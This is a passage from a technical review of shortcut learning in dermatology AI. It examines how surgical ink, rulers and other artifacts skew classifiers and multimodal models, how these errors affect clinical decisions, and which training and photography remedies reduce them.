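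An encoder can also link a cue to a diagnosis before any language model is involved. In *RAVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) give the example of a VLM fine-tuned on a small set of captioned animal pictures in which butterflies usually sit on flowers. The model may learn to associate flowers with the word "butterfly", and then make errors on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with them. Similarly, a model that associated ink with melanoma could miss melanomas without ink and raise false alarms for moles with it. They studied this problem in 654 fine-tuned VLMs, using simple synthetic pictures and everyday photographs, but didn't test whether an LMM built on such an encoder makes the same errors.

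Developers often leave the encoder unchanged when they adapt an LMM to medicine. For example, *SkinCLIP-VL* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) connects a fixed CLIP encoder to Qwen2.5-VL, an open LMM, and trains only a small number of added weights for skin cancer diagnosis. This training can change how the rest of the model responds to ink or redness, but it can't remove them from the encoder's output. If ink is more common in the training pictures of cancer, the model may learn to respond more strongly to it.

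Dreyer and colleagues found that, on everyday photographs, CLIP was less prone to spurious correlations when they compared its image vectors with text than when they trained a linear classifier on the same vectors. The linear classifier learns from one dataset's labels, so it can also learn correlations that just happen to hold in that dataset. An LMM that answers a zero-shot prompt hasn't been fitted to ISIC or DDI in this way, so the effect of red on the classifier is a poor guide to the size of any effect on an LMM.

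Some of the image encoder's information is also lost before the model answers. Wang and colleagues compared MedGemma-4B with its own image encoder, MedSigLIP, on four datasets of skin diseases. They gave neither any labeled examples, and had the encoder choose the disease name whose text vector was most similar to the image's vector. The encoder was 8 to 13 percentage points more accurate on all four datasets.

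This loss could weaken or strengthen shortcuts. If the language model uses little of the encoder's output, it may not use the ink either. But if it mainly loses fine details, such as an irregular pigment network, a patch of purple ink could have more influence on its answer. Researchers could test this by adding ink to photographs and measuring how much the encoder's classification and the LMM's answer each change.

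### Medical LMMs beyond OpenFlamingo

Janizek and colleagues also ranked concepts for OpenFlamingo-4B on 400 chest X-rays, half of them normal. "Wiring" was among the words that most favored "abnormal", and the X-rays that matched it showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices. Like ink, these are traces of a doctor's earlier decision about the patient. The team calls this an obvious shortcut but reports no test that adds or removes the wires, so it remains a hypothesis about the model.

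Written notes can have a similar influence. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) reports tests on real dermatology consultations that included the referring clinician's notes. GPT-4.1 was right in 32% of cases when the notes didn't hint at the diagnosis and in 47% when they did. A hint in the notes and a pen mark on the skin both reflect another clinician's suspicion, but the notes are text, so this result doesn't show how GPT-4.1 responds to pen marks.

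Other tests check whether a medical LMM uses the picture at all. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) blanks, scrambles or removes the picture, or swaps it for a similar one, and counts a model as visually reliant if its answer changes. A model that depended entirely on ink would pass, because its answer would change when the ink disappeared with the rest of the picture.

No published test seems to add or remove a cue such as ink, a ruler or a body part in skin photographs and measure how a 2026 frontier model's answers change. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three recent low- to mid-priced models on patient-submitted photographs. The models agreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians agreed with each other, or slightly less often, depending on the measure.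 Good agreement on such photographs doesn't rule out that the models respond to surgical ink, because few patients' own photographs will contain any.

The closest test of frontier models uses other kinds of medical image. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used software to erase lesions from colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, ultrasound images and brain and body scans. He then asked nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, whether the lesion was there. As a control, he erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion intact. The main measure is

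$$
\text{ESG}=P(\text{absent or refer}\mid\text{lesion erased})-P(\text{absent or refer}\mid\text{other patch erased})
$$

where "refer" means that the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that reacts equally to any edit. A perfect model would score 1. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, and they still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions.

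Those percentages probably overstate the problem, because erasing a lesion can leave other signs of disease. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images Gurram had edited, called the finding present in 55% of their readings of erased images, a rate within the models' range. The result is more convincing for colonoscopy, where the physicians found no polyp in most of their readings of erased images, but the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

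A model that still reports a polyp after someone has erased it from the image must be responding to the question, to traces of the polyp or to the rest of the picture. Gurram's test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the same design could test whether models rely on pen marks when they classify skin lesions. A researcher could erase the marks from photographs of real lesions, erase equally large patches of plain skin as a control, and compare how often the model's verdict changes. This requires only the model's written answers, so outsiders could run the test on commercial models.

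## How shortcuts change clinical errors

A model that relies on ink as a sign of cancer can raise false alarms at clinics where doctors mark lesions before photographing them. It may also miss cancers in photos that patients take at home, where the skin is unmarked. These predictions are based on tests that mostly used dermoscopic images and image-only classifiers. The tests didn't follow patients, so they don't show that a shortcut has harmed anyone.

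### A second opinion that repeats the first

A dermatologist who is worried about a mole may outline it in ink for biopsy, photograph it and ask a model for a second opinion. If the model relies on the ink, its answer partly reflects the dermatologist's own suspicion. The dermatologist may then count that suspicion twice, once as a clinical impression and once as the model's agreement.

The likelihood ratio shows how much a "malignant" verdict should count. It is the factor by which the verdict multiplies the odds of cancer:

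$$
LR_+=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}
$$

The rates in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* give a positive likelihood ratio of 6.0 for pictures without ink and 1.8 for pictures with it. If the dermatologist starts from a 30% chance of melanoma, a "malignant" verdict should raise it to 72% without ink but only to 44% with ink. A dermatologist who knows only the classifier's accuracy on pictures without ink would wrongly arrive at 72% for an inked lesion. Both probabilities are somewhat too high in practice, because the dermatologist and the classifier look at the same lesion and will often make the same mistake.

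The text given to a model can also contain a doctor's opinion. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, GPT-4.1 was right more often when the referring clinician's notes hinted at the diagnosis. Such hints are useful if the clinician is right, but an independent check matters most when the clinician is wrong.

### 1,000 lesions with and without ink

Chiou and colleagues found melanoma, invasive or in situ, in 93 of the 1,046 biopsied lesions in MIDAS, or about 9%. At that rate, a hypothetical set of 1,000 lesions would include 90 melanomas and 910 other lesions. The table applies the ink study's rates to this set and treats all 910 other lesions as nevi, the only benign lesions in that study.

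| | No ink | Ink on every lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas detected | 86 | 90 |
| Melanomas missed | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms | 145 | 493 |
| Benign lesions called benign | 765 | 417 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 15% |

The positive predictive value, $TP/(TP+FP)$, is the share of "malignant" classifications that are correct. More than one in three lesions classified as malignant are melanomas when no ink is present, compared with fewer than one in six when ink is present.

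The increase in false alarms is well supported. The study's 95% confidence intervals for specificity correspond to 93–218 false alarms without ink and 408–576 with it. The estimate of four missed melanomas is much less certain because it is based on one missed melanoma among 23. Even with ink, the lower confidence limit for sensitivity (85.7%) corresponds to 13 missed melanomas out of 90.

The harm from these false alarms depends on how the clinic uses the model's result. If all 1,000 patients will have a biopsy anyway, the 350 extra false alarms lead to no extra biopsies, though they may frighten patients who see them. They matter more if the clinic uses the result to decide who gets an urgent appointment, or if it leads a hesitant doctor to do a biopsy. The positive predictive value also falls when melanoma is rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, it would be about 6% without ink and 2% with it.

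### Home photographs and body sites

The ink study's classifier detected 22 of 23 melanomas without any ink, so the lack of ink caused few misses at the threshold it used. Misses are more likely if a developer chooses the threshold using marked pictures. Suppose ink triples the odds of malignancy that a model assigns, and the developer sets the threshold at 60% to limit false alarms. A melanoma that scores 50% on appearance alone would score 75% when marked at the clinic, and the model would classify it as malignant. In the patient's own unmarked photograph it would score 50%, and the model would classify it as benign. The same would happen to every lesion that scores between 33% and 60% on appearance alone, so a threshold set to limit false alarms at the clinic would miss cancers in photographs taken at home.

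A cue that lowers the malignancy score can directly cause a model to miss cancers. OpenFlamingo-4B gave lower scores to faces, necks and scalps, though only in pictures without a lesion. If the effect also occurs in pictures with lesions, the model would miss more cancers on some of the skin that gets the most sun.

One study of other LMMs found no sign of this problem. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 and DermFlow, a commercial dermatology model built on Claude, on clinical photographs of pigmented lesions. Both did best on the head and face. Claude listed a diagnosis in the right category for 12 of the 14 lesions there (86%), compared with 74% of lesions overall. But the clinicians also did best on the head and face, so those lesions may have been easier to diagnose. Accuracy on 14 lesions is also a poor measure of how many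 cancers a model would miss.

### How a good test result can hide the problem

A developer who tests a model on images from the hospital that supplied the training data may find that ink improves the results. Suppose that 60% of the 90 melanomas and 10% of the 910 benign lesions have ink next to them. At the ink study's rates, the classifier would detect 88 melanomas and raise about 179 false alarms. Its sensitivity would be 98% and its specificity 80%, compared with 96% and 84% if no lesion had ink. The classifier would misclassify more than half of the benign lesions with ink, but these overall figures would not show that.

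Overall accuracy can even improve while a model misses more cancers. In the clinic from the earlier body-site example, a quarter of the 1,000 lesions are malignant, and half of the malignant lesions and a quarter of the benign ones are on the face and neck. Suppose a model lowers its scores for face and neck lesions, so that its sensitivity there drops from 80% to 60% and its specificity rises from 70% to 85%. It would miss 25 more cancers and raise 28 fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy would rise slightly.

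Testing a classifier on images from a new hospital can reveal problems. All four image-only classifiers that Chiou and colleagues tested on MIDAS did worse than in their original evaluations. ModelDerm's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.68, and DeepDerm's accuracy at sorting lesions into three broad classes fell from 72% to 43%. Relying on a single metric can be misleading. ADAE, a melanoma classifier for dermoscopic images, still detected 97% of melanomas, and its AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.82, but its specificity was just 13%.

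A drop in accuracy at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the diseases and cameras there also differ. Chiou and colleagues cite an earlier ISIC competition in which classifiers lost accuracy on outside images for reasons that included changes in the mix of diseases, conditions missing from the training data, and artifacts such as hair and pen marks.

### The accuracy of recent LMMs

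LMMs scored very differently in tests published in 2025 and 2026. *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 clinical close-ups from ISIC, half of them malignant. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) used 52 dermoscopic images, half melanomas and half nevi. *Evaluating GPT-4o for Automated Classification of Skin Lesions Using the HAM10000 Dataset* (Chetla, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 700 dermoscopic images, 100 for each of seven diagnoses. The rates for GPT-4o measure how well it separated melanoma from the other six diagnoses.

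| Study | Model | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrei and colleagues | GPT-5 | clinical | 48% | 82% |
| | Gemini 3 | clinical | 48% | 94% |
| | Grok 4 | clinical | 52% | 82% |
| *AI in Dermato-Oncology* | Claude Opus 4.7 | dermoscopic | 62% | 65% |
| | GPT-5.4 | dermoscopic | 38% | 77% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | dermoscopic | 15% | 100% |
| Chetla and colleagues | GPT-4o | dermoscopic | 95% | 45% |

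The text of the GPT-4o letter gives a specificity of 48.8%, but its table gives 44.8%, which fits the published precision.

The studies in the table used different pictures and prompts, so their results can't be used to rank the models, but they do show that LMMs can make opposite errors. GPT-4o called 331 of 600 non-melanoma lesions melanoma, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of 26 melanomas and raised no false alarms. If ink raised both models' melanoma scores, GPT-4o would raise even more false alarms, but Gemini 3.1 Pro might find some of the melanomas it misses.

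Asking a second chatbot may not help much. All three models in the study by Andrei and colleagues missed the same 20 of 50 malignant lesions, whereas independent errors would have produced about six or seven such lesions. The team suggests that the 20 lesions may have lacked the usual signs of melanoma, but the models may instead rely on similar cues, and the study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

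These results also exclude models that refused to answer. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Claude models refused to give Andrei and colleagues a diagnosis. A month later, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the dermoscopic questions, but through the companies' own websites and with a different prompt.

*ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis* reports overall accuracy for basal cell carcinoma of 75% for ChatGPT-5, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 540 clinical photographs. Calling all of those lesions carcinomas would have been 54% accurate. On 232 dermoscopic images, Claude was the most accurate at 70%, and ChatGPT-5 dropped to 55%. The carcinomas and the lesions that resemble them came from separate collections, so differences in cameras or marking habits could have correlated with the diagnosis. The models hadn't trained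 on these labels, but one that already associated ink with cancer would have gained or lost accuracy depending on which collection had more ink markings.

None of these studies appears to have added or removed a clinical artifact to see whether the models' classifications changed. The dermoscopic images in *AI in Dermato-Oncology* were cropped to the lesion, which reduces cues from the surroundings but doesn't test whether they affect the classification. Andrei and colleagues checked their photographs for focus and lighting, but these checks don't prevent ink marks on the skin from influencing the result.

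### Marked and unmarked lesions in clinical photographs

Unlike the other studies, the DermFlow study reports results separately for lesions with and without a clinical marker, such as a line from a surgical pen. Of its 68 lesions, 39 (57%) had a marker, whereas Wegley and colleagues found ink in only 2.5% of the dermoscopic images in ISIC 2019. The DermFlow lesions came from one university's clinics, but the difference suggests that ink may be far more common in photographs from patients' charts than in the usual research collections.

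| | With a marker (39) | Without (29) |
|---|---|---|
| DermFlow, first diagnosis in the right category | 54% | 38% |
| Clinicians, first diagnosis in the right category | 38% | 38% |
| DermFlow, any listed diagnosis in the right category | 97% | 86% |
| Clinicians, any listed diagnosis in the right category | 77% | 66% |

Clinicians did 11 percentage points better on marked lesions when their whole list of diagnoses was counted, the same gain as DermFlow's. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* describes their performance as virtually unchanged by the marker, but that is true only of their first diagnosis. They had usually made their diagnoses before anyone drew on the skin, so the marker can't have helped them. The marked lesions were probably easier, which could also explain DermFlow's gain on the whole list.

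The difference in DermFlow's first diagnosis is harder to dismiss, since the clinicians showed no similar difference. But it is only 21 of 39 lesions against 11 of 29, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If DermFlow treated ink as a sign of cancer, that probably raised its accuracy, because 49 of the 68 lesions were melanomas. A clinic could settle this by photographing each lesion just before and just after marking it.

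The study also reports a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89% for DermFlow, compared with 82% and 53% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 67% and 84% for the clinicians. These rates aren't comparable with those in the earlier table, because an answer seems to have counted as correct if any listed diagnosis was in the right category. The correct answers behind the rates (46 melanomas and 17 other lesions for DermFlow) add up to exactly the number of lesions that met this criterion. The models could list up to six diagnoses, so a list with one malignant, one atypical and one benign diagnosis would have been correct for every lesion. DermFlow's lists led to a biopsy recommendation for 65 of the 68 lesions.

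DermFlow also received the patients' histories and Claude didn't, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the history from the effect of the dermatology training. One of the study's authors helped guide DermFlow's development.

### What a written explanation reveals

An LMM can generate reasons for its verdict, such as an irregular border or several colors, but there is little reason to expect them to include ink when the model relied on it. When the explanation comes after the verdict, the model generates words that fit that verdict. Medical texts justify a diagnosis of melanoma by border and color, and hardly ever by a pen mark, so the explanation is likely to mention border and color even if ink raised the score. Asking for the reasons first doesn't solve the problem, since ink could influence both the reasons and the verdict.

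No published dermatology study seems to have added ink to a photograph and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. The closest evidence comes from *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, where a misleading label supplied with the image changed the models' classification while their other outputs and stated confidence stayed much the same. A doctor reading those outputs would not have known that something other than the lesion had changed the classification. This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because the prompt asked for fixed items such as body site and lesion size, not for reasons.

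The same prompt asked whether the patient had a family history of melanoma, and the models answered even though no picture of a mole can show this. A prompt that allowed "unknown" might have led to fewer unsupported answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's text describes what it detected in the image.

Stated confidence isn't much of a guide either. In tests by Andrei and colleagues, Gemini 3's confidence averaged 86% when it was right and 84% when it was wrong. For GPT-5 and Grok 4, the averages were about 83% when right and 75% when wrong. The team also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the stated probability of cancer and the outcome (1 for malignant, 0 for benign). Lower is better, and answering 50% for every lesion gives 0.25. Gemini 3 scored 0.248, and Grok 4, the best of the three, scored 0.217.

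Researchers could test explanations directly by adding ink to photographs of real lesions and looking at the cases in which the verdict changes:

$$
D=\frac{\text{changed verdicts whose explanation names the ink}}{\text{all changed verdicts}}
$$

If $D$ is close to 0, a doctor can't rely on the explanation to reveal the shortcut. A high $D$ would be more encouraging, but a model might mention ink whenever it is visible, so the researchers would also need to count how often the explanation mentions ink when the verdict stays the same.

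### When a model with a shortcut still helps

A model that relies on ink can still be better than no model. In the illustration, a clinic that biopsies all 1,000 lesions removes 910 benign ones. If it biopsied only the lesions that the classifier labeled malignant, it would spare 417 of those patients a biopsy, even with ink in every picture. It would miss no melanomas at the study's observed sensitivity, though the confidence interval allows up to 13. Photographing the lesions before marking them would spare 765 patients a biopsy, but at the study's rates the classifier would miss four melanomas. The clinic could lower the threshold to try to catch them, with some extra false positives.

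Doctors use context as well. The dermatologists in MIDAS saw their patients in person and knew their histories, and in their first diagnosis they identified 78% of malignant lesions with a specificity of 80%. It would be odd to forbid a model to use information that a good doctor would ask for. But a dermatologist knows who drew the line around a mole and why, and so can disregard it, while a model that has learned only that ink is associated with cancer can't.

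Extra context doesn't always help a model. When Chetla and colleagues gave GPT-4o the patient's age, sex and body site, it misclassified 71 fewer lesions as melanoma but missed 12 more of the 100 melanomas. Dermatology Times reports similarly mixed results for PanDerm, a dermatology image model that isn't an LMM, in a comparison with 652 physicians. Adding clinical photographs and patient data to the dermoscopic images raised PanDerm's specificity from 94% to 97%. But the version with the extra information did worse than the physicians at choosing among nine diagnoses, a task on which their average accuracy was 66%.

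A model is most useful as a second opinion when it is right about lesions the doctor gets wrong. All four classifiers in MIDAS failed on 27 lesions, and the dermatologists' first diagnosis was right for only 52% of these, compared with 79% overall. Some lesions are evidently hard for both dermatologists and classifiers, and a model adds little to the diagnosis of those lesions.

To find out whether a model helps, a specialist clinic could have its doctors record a decision for each consecutive patient before and after seeing the model's answer. Pathology would then show how many of the changed decisions were improvements. Photographing each lesion before and after marking would show how many of those changes depended on ink. The test should also include difficult cases. The PanDerm comparison deliberately kept rare lesions and pictures of ordinary, uneven quality, according to The ASCO Post's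 *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

An app for patients needs a different and much larger study. The pictures have to come from users who haven't seen a doctor, and someone has to follow up the lesions the model classifies as benign, because otherwise nobody would notice a missed melanoma. The DermFlow study reports a melanoma prevalence of 0.1–0.2% in typical dermatology screening. At that rate, a study would have to enroll 50,000 to 100,000 people to include 100 with melanoma.

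## Ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts

Developers can remove a cue from the images, change how they train a model, or edit the trained model. People who use a commercial LMM can't retrain or edit it, but they control the photograph and the prompt. A remedy aimed at one cue often doesn't stop a model from using others. Almost all the evidence on remedies comes from image-only classifiers and dermoscopic images.

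### Painting over colored patches

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta and colleagues used ISIC images in which 46% of 19,298 benign lesions had a colored patch beside them and none of the 2,506 malignant ones did. They trained an ordinary classifier and measured its reliance on the patches in two ways. First, they removed the patches from benign test images by inpainting, in which a second network fills the gap with skin-colored pixels. Second, they pasted patches copied from benign images into malignant test images and kept the 361 pictures in which the patch didn't cover the lesion. They then inpainted the patches in the training images, retrained the classifier and repeated both tests.

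| Test images | Correct, original classifier | Correct, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same, patch painted over | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |

A pasted patch made the original classifier miss about 251 more of the 361 cancers. This weakness was hard to see from its 75% specificity on the whole test set, a figure that averages 99.9% on benign lesions with patches and 53.7% on those without. The patches explain only part of this gap. Specificity on the patched lesions was still 78.8% after inpainting removed the patches, so those lesions were probably easier to recognize as benign.

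Retraining nearly solved the problem for benign lesions, but a pasted patch still made the classifier miss about 118 more cancers. Painting skin over the same area had no such effect, so the patches didn't cause these errors by covering something important. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier reacted unpredictably to an object it had never seen. Alternatively, their software may have failed to find some patches and left them in the benign training images.

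Inpainting can also become a new cue, because only benign training images contained painted areas. The team found little evidence of this, but their figures give some reason for concern. Painting over random areas in test images without patches made the original classifier miss about 16 more of 492 cancers and the retrained one about 37 more. Developers could prevent this by painting over random areas in malignant training images too.

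Painting over patches requires a second network and an outline of every patch. The method works only for cues that someone has noticed and can outline, so it can't remove a pink tint. It can also do harm. When Pewton and colleagues painted over dark corners, their network missed over 100 more melanomas.

### Cropping to the lesion

Cropping removes every cue outside the lesion, including cues nobody has identified. It raised specificity in the 2019 ink study, and *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* describes a more drastic version called NoiseCrop. Software outlines the lesion, replaces everything else with random colored noise, and enlarges the lesion to fill the picture, which also removes information about its size.

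The team tested NoiseCrop on a "trap set", a split of the data in which most artifacts correlate positively with melanoma in the training images and negatively in the test images, or the reverse. Rulers, for example, had a correlation of 0.35 with melanoma in training and −0.34 in testing. An ordinary classifier had an AUC of only 0.58 on the trap set, but more than 0.72 when the team applied NoiseCrop to the test images, without retraining. The classifier had evidently learned something useful about lesions, even though using artifacts helped it classify the training images.

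Removing the skin outside the lesion's outline also removes any real information that skin contains. The classifier can still use anything inside the outline, including a hair or a line of ink across the lesion.

### Repainting the surrounding skin

*CAMEO* (September 2026) replaces the surrounding skin in training images instead of removing it from test images. The software uses heat maps to estimate where the lesion is, copies that area unchanged and paints textured synthetic skin around it, in tones from Fitzpatrick skin type I to VI. It does this equally for melanomas and other lesions, so that painted skin doesn't become associated with either.

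The developers then placed each of 150 dermoscopic lesions on six synthetic skin tones. An ordinary classifier changed its classification in 19.8% of these pictures, and the CAMEO classifier did so in 5.4%. Over five training runs, repainting the test images lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and CAMEO's by 2.1. Both had about the same accuracy on the unaltered images (83% and 84%).

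An earlier version filled the background with a single flat color. Its accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary images to 56% on images with textured backgrounds, apparently because the flat color had become a new shortcut. Random textured backgrounds that didn't imitate skin tones worked as well as realistic ones.

It is less clear that repainting the background made the classifier more stable. The test and training pictures came from the same repainting process, so CAMEO's stability may come partly from training on such pictures. Another version changed only the lesion's color and brightness. It trained on more images and lost just 0.6 points on the repainted test set, though in a single run.

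CAMEO's results on real dark skin are disappointing. Of 100 dermoscopic images, it classified 66 correctly, and the ordinary classifier 64. On the 63 images that most resembled the training data, CAMEO's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary classifier. A third classifier, trained without repainting on a larger set with few melanomas, classified 82 of the 100 correctly. A classifier that gives the same answer on different synthetic backgrounds is therefore not necessarily accurate on dark skin.

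Repainting doesn't require hand-drawn outlines, but the automatic outlines it uses are rough. Their average Jaccard index against dermatologists' outlines was 0.42, so the software must often paint over part of a lesion or leave some of the original skin in place.

### Penalizing the wrong explanation

Rieger and colleagues leave the pictures alone and change what training rewards. Ordinary training penalizes only wrong answers. Their method also penalizes the network when a patch contributes to its answer:

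$$
\min_\theta\;\sum_i -\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i\left|\beta_\theta(x_i,S_i)-e_i\right|
$$

The first sum is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y_i$ a low probability. In the second, $S_i$ is the set of pixels in the patch in image $x_i$, $\beta_\theta$ is their contribution to the output, and $e_i$ is the contribution they should make, which is zero for a patch. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second sum relative to the first. To calculate $\beta_\theta$, the method splits the output of every layer into a part that comes from the patch and a part that comes from everything else.

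On ISIC test images without patches, the AUC rose from 0.87 with ordinary training to 0.89 with the penalty. Discarding every training image with a patch, the easiest remedy, did almost as well, at 0.88. None of the malignant test images had a patch, so these scores don't measure how the network would classify a cancer next to one. The pasting test by Nauta and colleagues would measure that.

Someone also has to locate the patches. Rieger and colleagues saved a lot of this work by writing rules that flag areas whose color differs from typical light skin. On photographs of dark skin, such rules could flag the skin itself as a patch. An older method that penalizes gradients scored only 0.75, but it needed so much memory that the team had to train it with small batches and couldn't tune it properly.

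The penalty applies only to the areas someone has marked. If rulers are also associated with cancer in the training data, the network can still lower its error by using them.

### Unlearning seven artifacts

Bissoto and colleagues (2020) tried to make a network forget artifacts altogether. They attached seven small classifiers to its early layers, one each for dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. These learned to detect the artifacts, while the early layers learned to make that harder without losing what the diagnosis needs. In effect, the early layers minimized

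$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{diagnosis}}-0.3\sum_{j=1}^{7}\mathcal{L}_j
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the error of the classifier for artifact $j$. The networks trained on dermoscopic images with exaggerated artifact correlations. The table gives their AUCs on a trap set and on the two kinds of image in the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy.

| Network | Training | Trap set | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical photographs |
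|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18 | Unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| ResNet18 | Background erased | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Inceptionv4 | Ordinary | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| ResNet152 | Unlearning | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

Unlearning raised ResNet18's performance on the trap set from worse than chance to about chance. The team highlights the improvement on clinical photographs, where the best score with unlearning was 0.701, from ResNet152, compared with 0.634 for Inceptionv4 without it. But these are different networks, and the table has no result for ResNet152 without unlearning. ResNet18 gained 2.4 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation across the five data splits.

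More training images and stronger artifact classifiers didn't help, possibly because the early layers can encode a ruler in a form that the small classifiers don't detect but the later layers still use. The method also can't remove a cue that nobody has labeled.

### Training for the worst group

*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* reports better results with a method called GroupDRO. The team sorted the training images into groups by diagnosis and by which of the seven artifacts they showed. There are $2\times 2^7=256$ possible groups, of which more than 90 contained images. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all images, while GroupDRO minimizes the error in the group where the network does worst:

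$$
\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\left[\ell_\theta(x,y)\right]
$$

where $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is the error on image $x$ with label $y$.

Suppose that in 95% of the training images, rulers appear beside melanomas but not beside benign lesions, and that the other 5% break this pattern. A network that relies on rulers might misclassify 5% of the images that fit the pattern and 60% of those that break it, for an average error of about 8%. A network that uses only the lesion might misclassify 12% of each group. Ordinary training would favor the ruler-based network because its average error is lower. GroupDRO would favor the lesion-based network because its error on its worst group is 12% instead of 60%.

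GroupDRO raised the AUC on the trap set from 0.58 to 0.68, and to 0.74 when combined with NoiseCrop. When the training and test images both had little artifact bias, GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training. That loss may be acceptable, since ordinary training can benefit from shortcuts on such test images. GroupDRO also needs artifact labels for every training image. In this study, automatic detectors produced most of the labels.

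They then tested the networks on four outside collections, including two of clinical photographs, with carcinomas excluded. Without cropping, GroupDRO did better than ordinary training on PH2, a small dermoscopic set. It also helped on the Atlas's clinical photographs when the training data were strongly biased, but not on the Atlas's dermoscopic images. With NoiseCrop, GroupDRO helped only on PAD-UFES-20, a set of 531 phone photographs, and did worse than ordinary training on the other collections.

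According to the team, the method works best when the artifacts look like those in the training images. PH2 has similar dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has similar ink, while the Atlas has rulers of a different style. The networks seem to have learned to ignore particular artifacts without learning to rely more on the lesion. If so, the problem could return when a clinic switches to a new kind of ruler.

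### Correcting the trained model

Retraining takes considerable resources, so Pahde and colleagues (2025) look for shortcuts inside a trained network and correct them there. They group images by which internal features contributed to the network's prediction, or group the features themselves, and look for outliers. In a network trained on ISIC 2019, they found features for rulers, hair and a bluish tint. An expert has to decide which outliers are shortcuts, because an unusual feature may instead represent a rare but valid sign of disease.

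The team then calculates a concept vector $h$ for the shortcut. One remedy removes that direction from the activations $a$ whenever the network classifies a picture. In its simplest form, with $h$ scaled to length 1, this is

$$
a'=a-(h\cdot a)\,h
$$

A gentler version does this only for pictures in which the network detects the artifact. The third remedy is to fine-tune the network briefly, with a penalty on how fast its output changes in the direction of $h$. Visual Concept Ranking uses much the same rate of change to find shortcuts in LMMs.

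To compare the remedies, the team added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to some of the melanoma images in the training data. They tested the networks on images without the circle and on images of every diagnosis with the circle added.

| Correction | Accuracy without the circle | Accuracy with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 28% |
| Remove the direction from every picture | 82% | 59% |
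| Remove it only where the network detects the circle | 87% | 60% |
| Train further with the penalty | 86% | 76% |

The penalty worked best, with almost no loss of accuracy. A black circle is easy to isolate, though, and real ink may be harder to separate from signs of cancer. Removing a direction also removes any other information encoded along it, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. When they removed the direction for brightness from every chest X-ray, accuracy on unaltered X-rays fell from 81% to 72%. They add that such edits may stop a network from using a shortcut without making it better at using valid signs.

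Dreyer and colleagues used a related method to reduce the effect of a red tint on a CLIP-based classifier, so correction can work with the kind of image encoder many LMMs have. An LMM's developers could try the same correction with the vectors from a concept ranking. Correcting for ink would be risky, because the vector for "tattoo" may overlap with those for purple or blue-black lesions.

### What users of an LMM can do

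Users who can't see a model's weights have fewer options, and most of the evidence for these is indirect.

| Step | Evidence | Cost | What it may leave or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the lesion before marking it | Tested on a dermoscopic classifier, not on an LMM | Almost nothing for new pictures | Rulers, shaved skin and other traces of suspicion |
| Crop the picture | Tested on classifiers, with mixed results | Context and color reference | The lesion looks larger |
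| Vary the in-context examples | LMMs follow skewed examples, but nobody seems to have tested variation as a remedy | Several queries per lesion | Cues that the whole pool of examples shares |
| Compare pictures with and without a cue | Tested on classifiers, and on small open LMMs with generated skin | A second picture and query | Any cue not tested |

The easiest step to recommend is photographing the lesion before marking the skin or placing a ruler beside it. If the surgeon needs a picture with the marks or ruler, the clinic can take a second one for the records and give the model the first. For old photographs, using an unmarked picture of the same lesion is much safer than erasing the ink with an image generator. *CAMEO* warns that generative models can silently alter a lesion's border or colors.

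A crop should keep a margin of normal skin on every side and use the same proportions for every lesion. This would remove most of a face or collar but keep normal skin for color comparison. A user could also submit both the full picture and the crop, and look again if the model's answers differ. No study described so far has tested this with an LMM, and a difference wouldn't show which answer was right.

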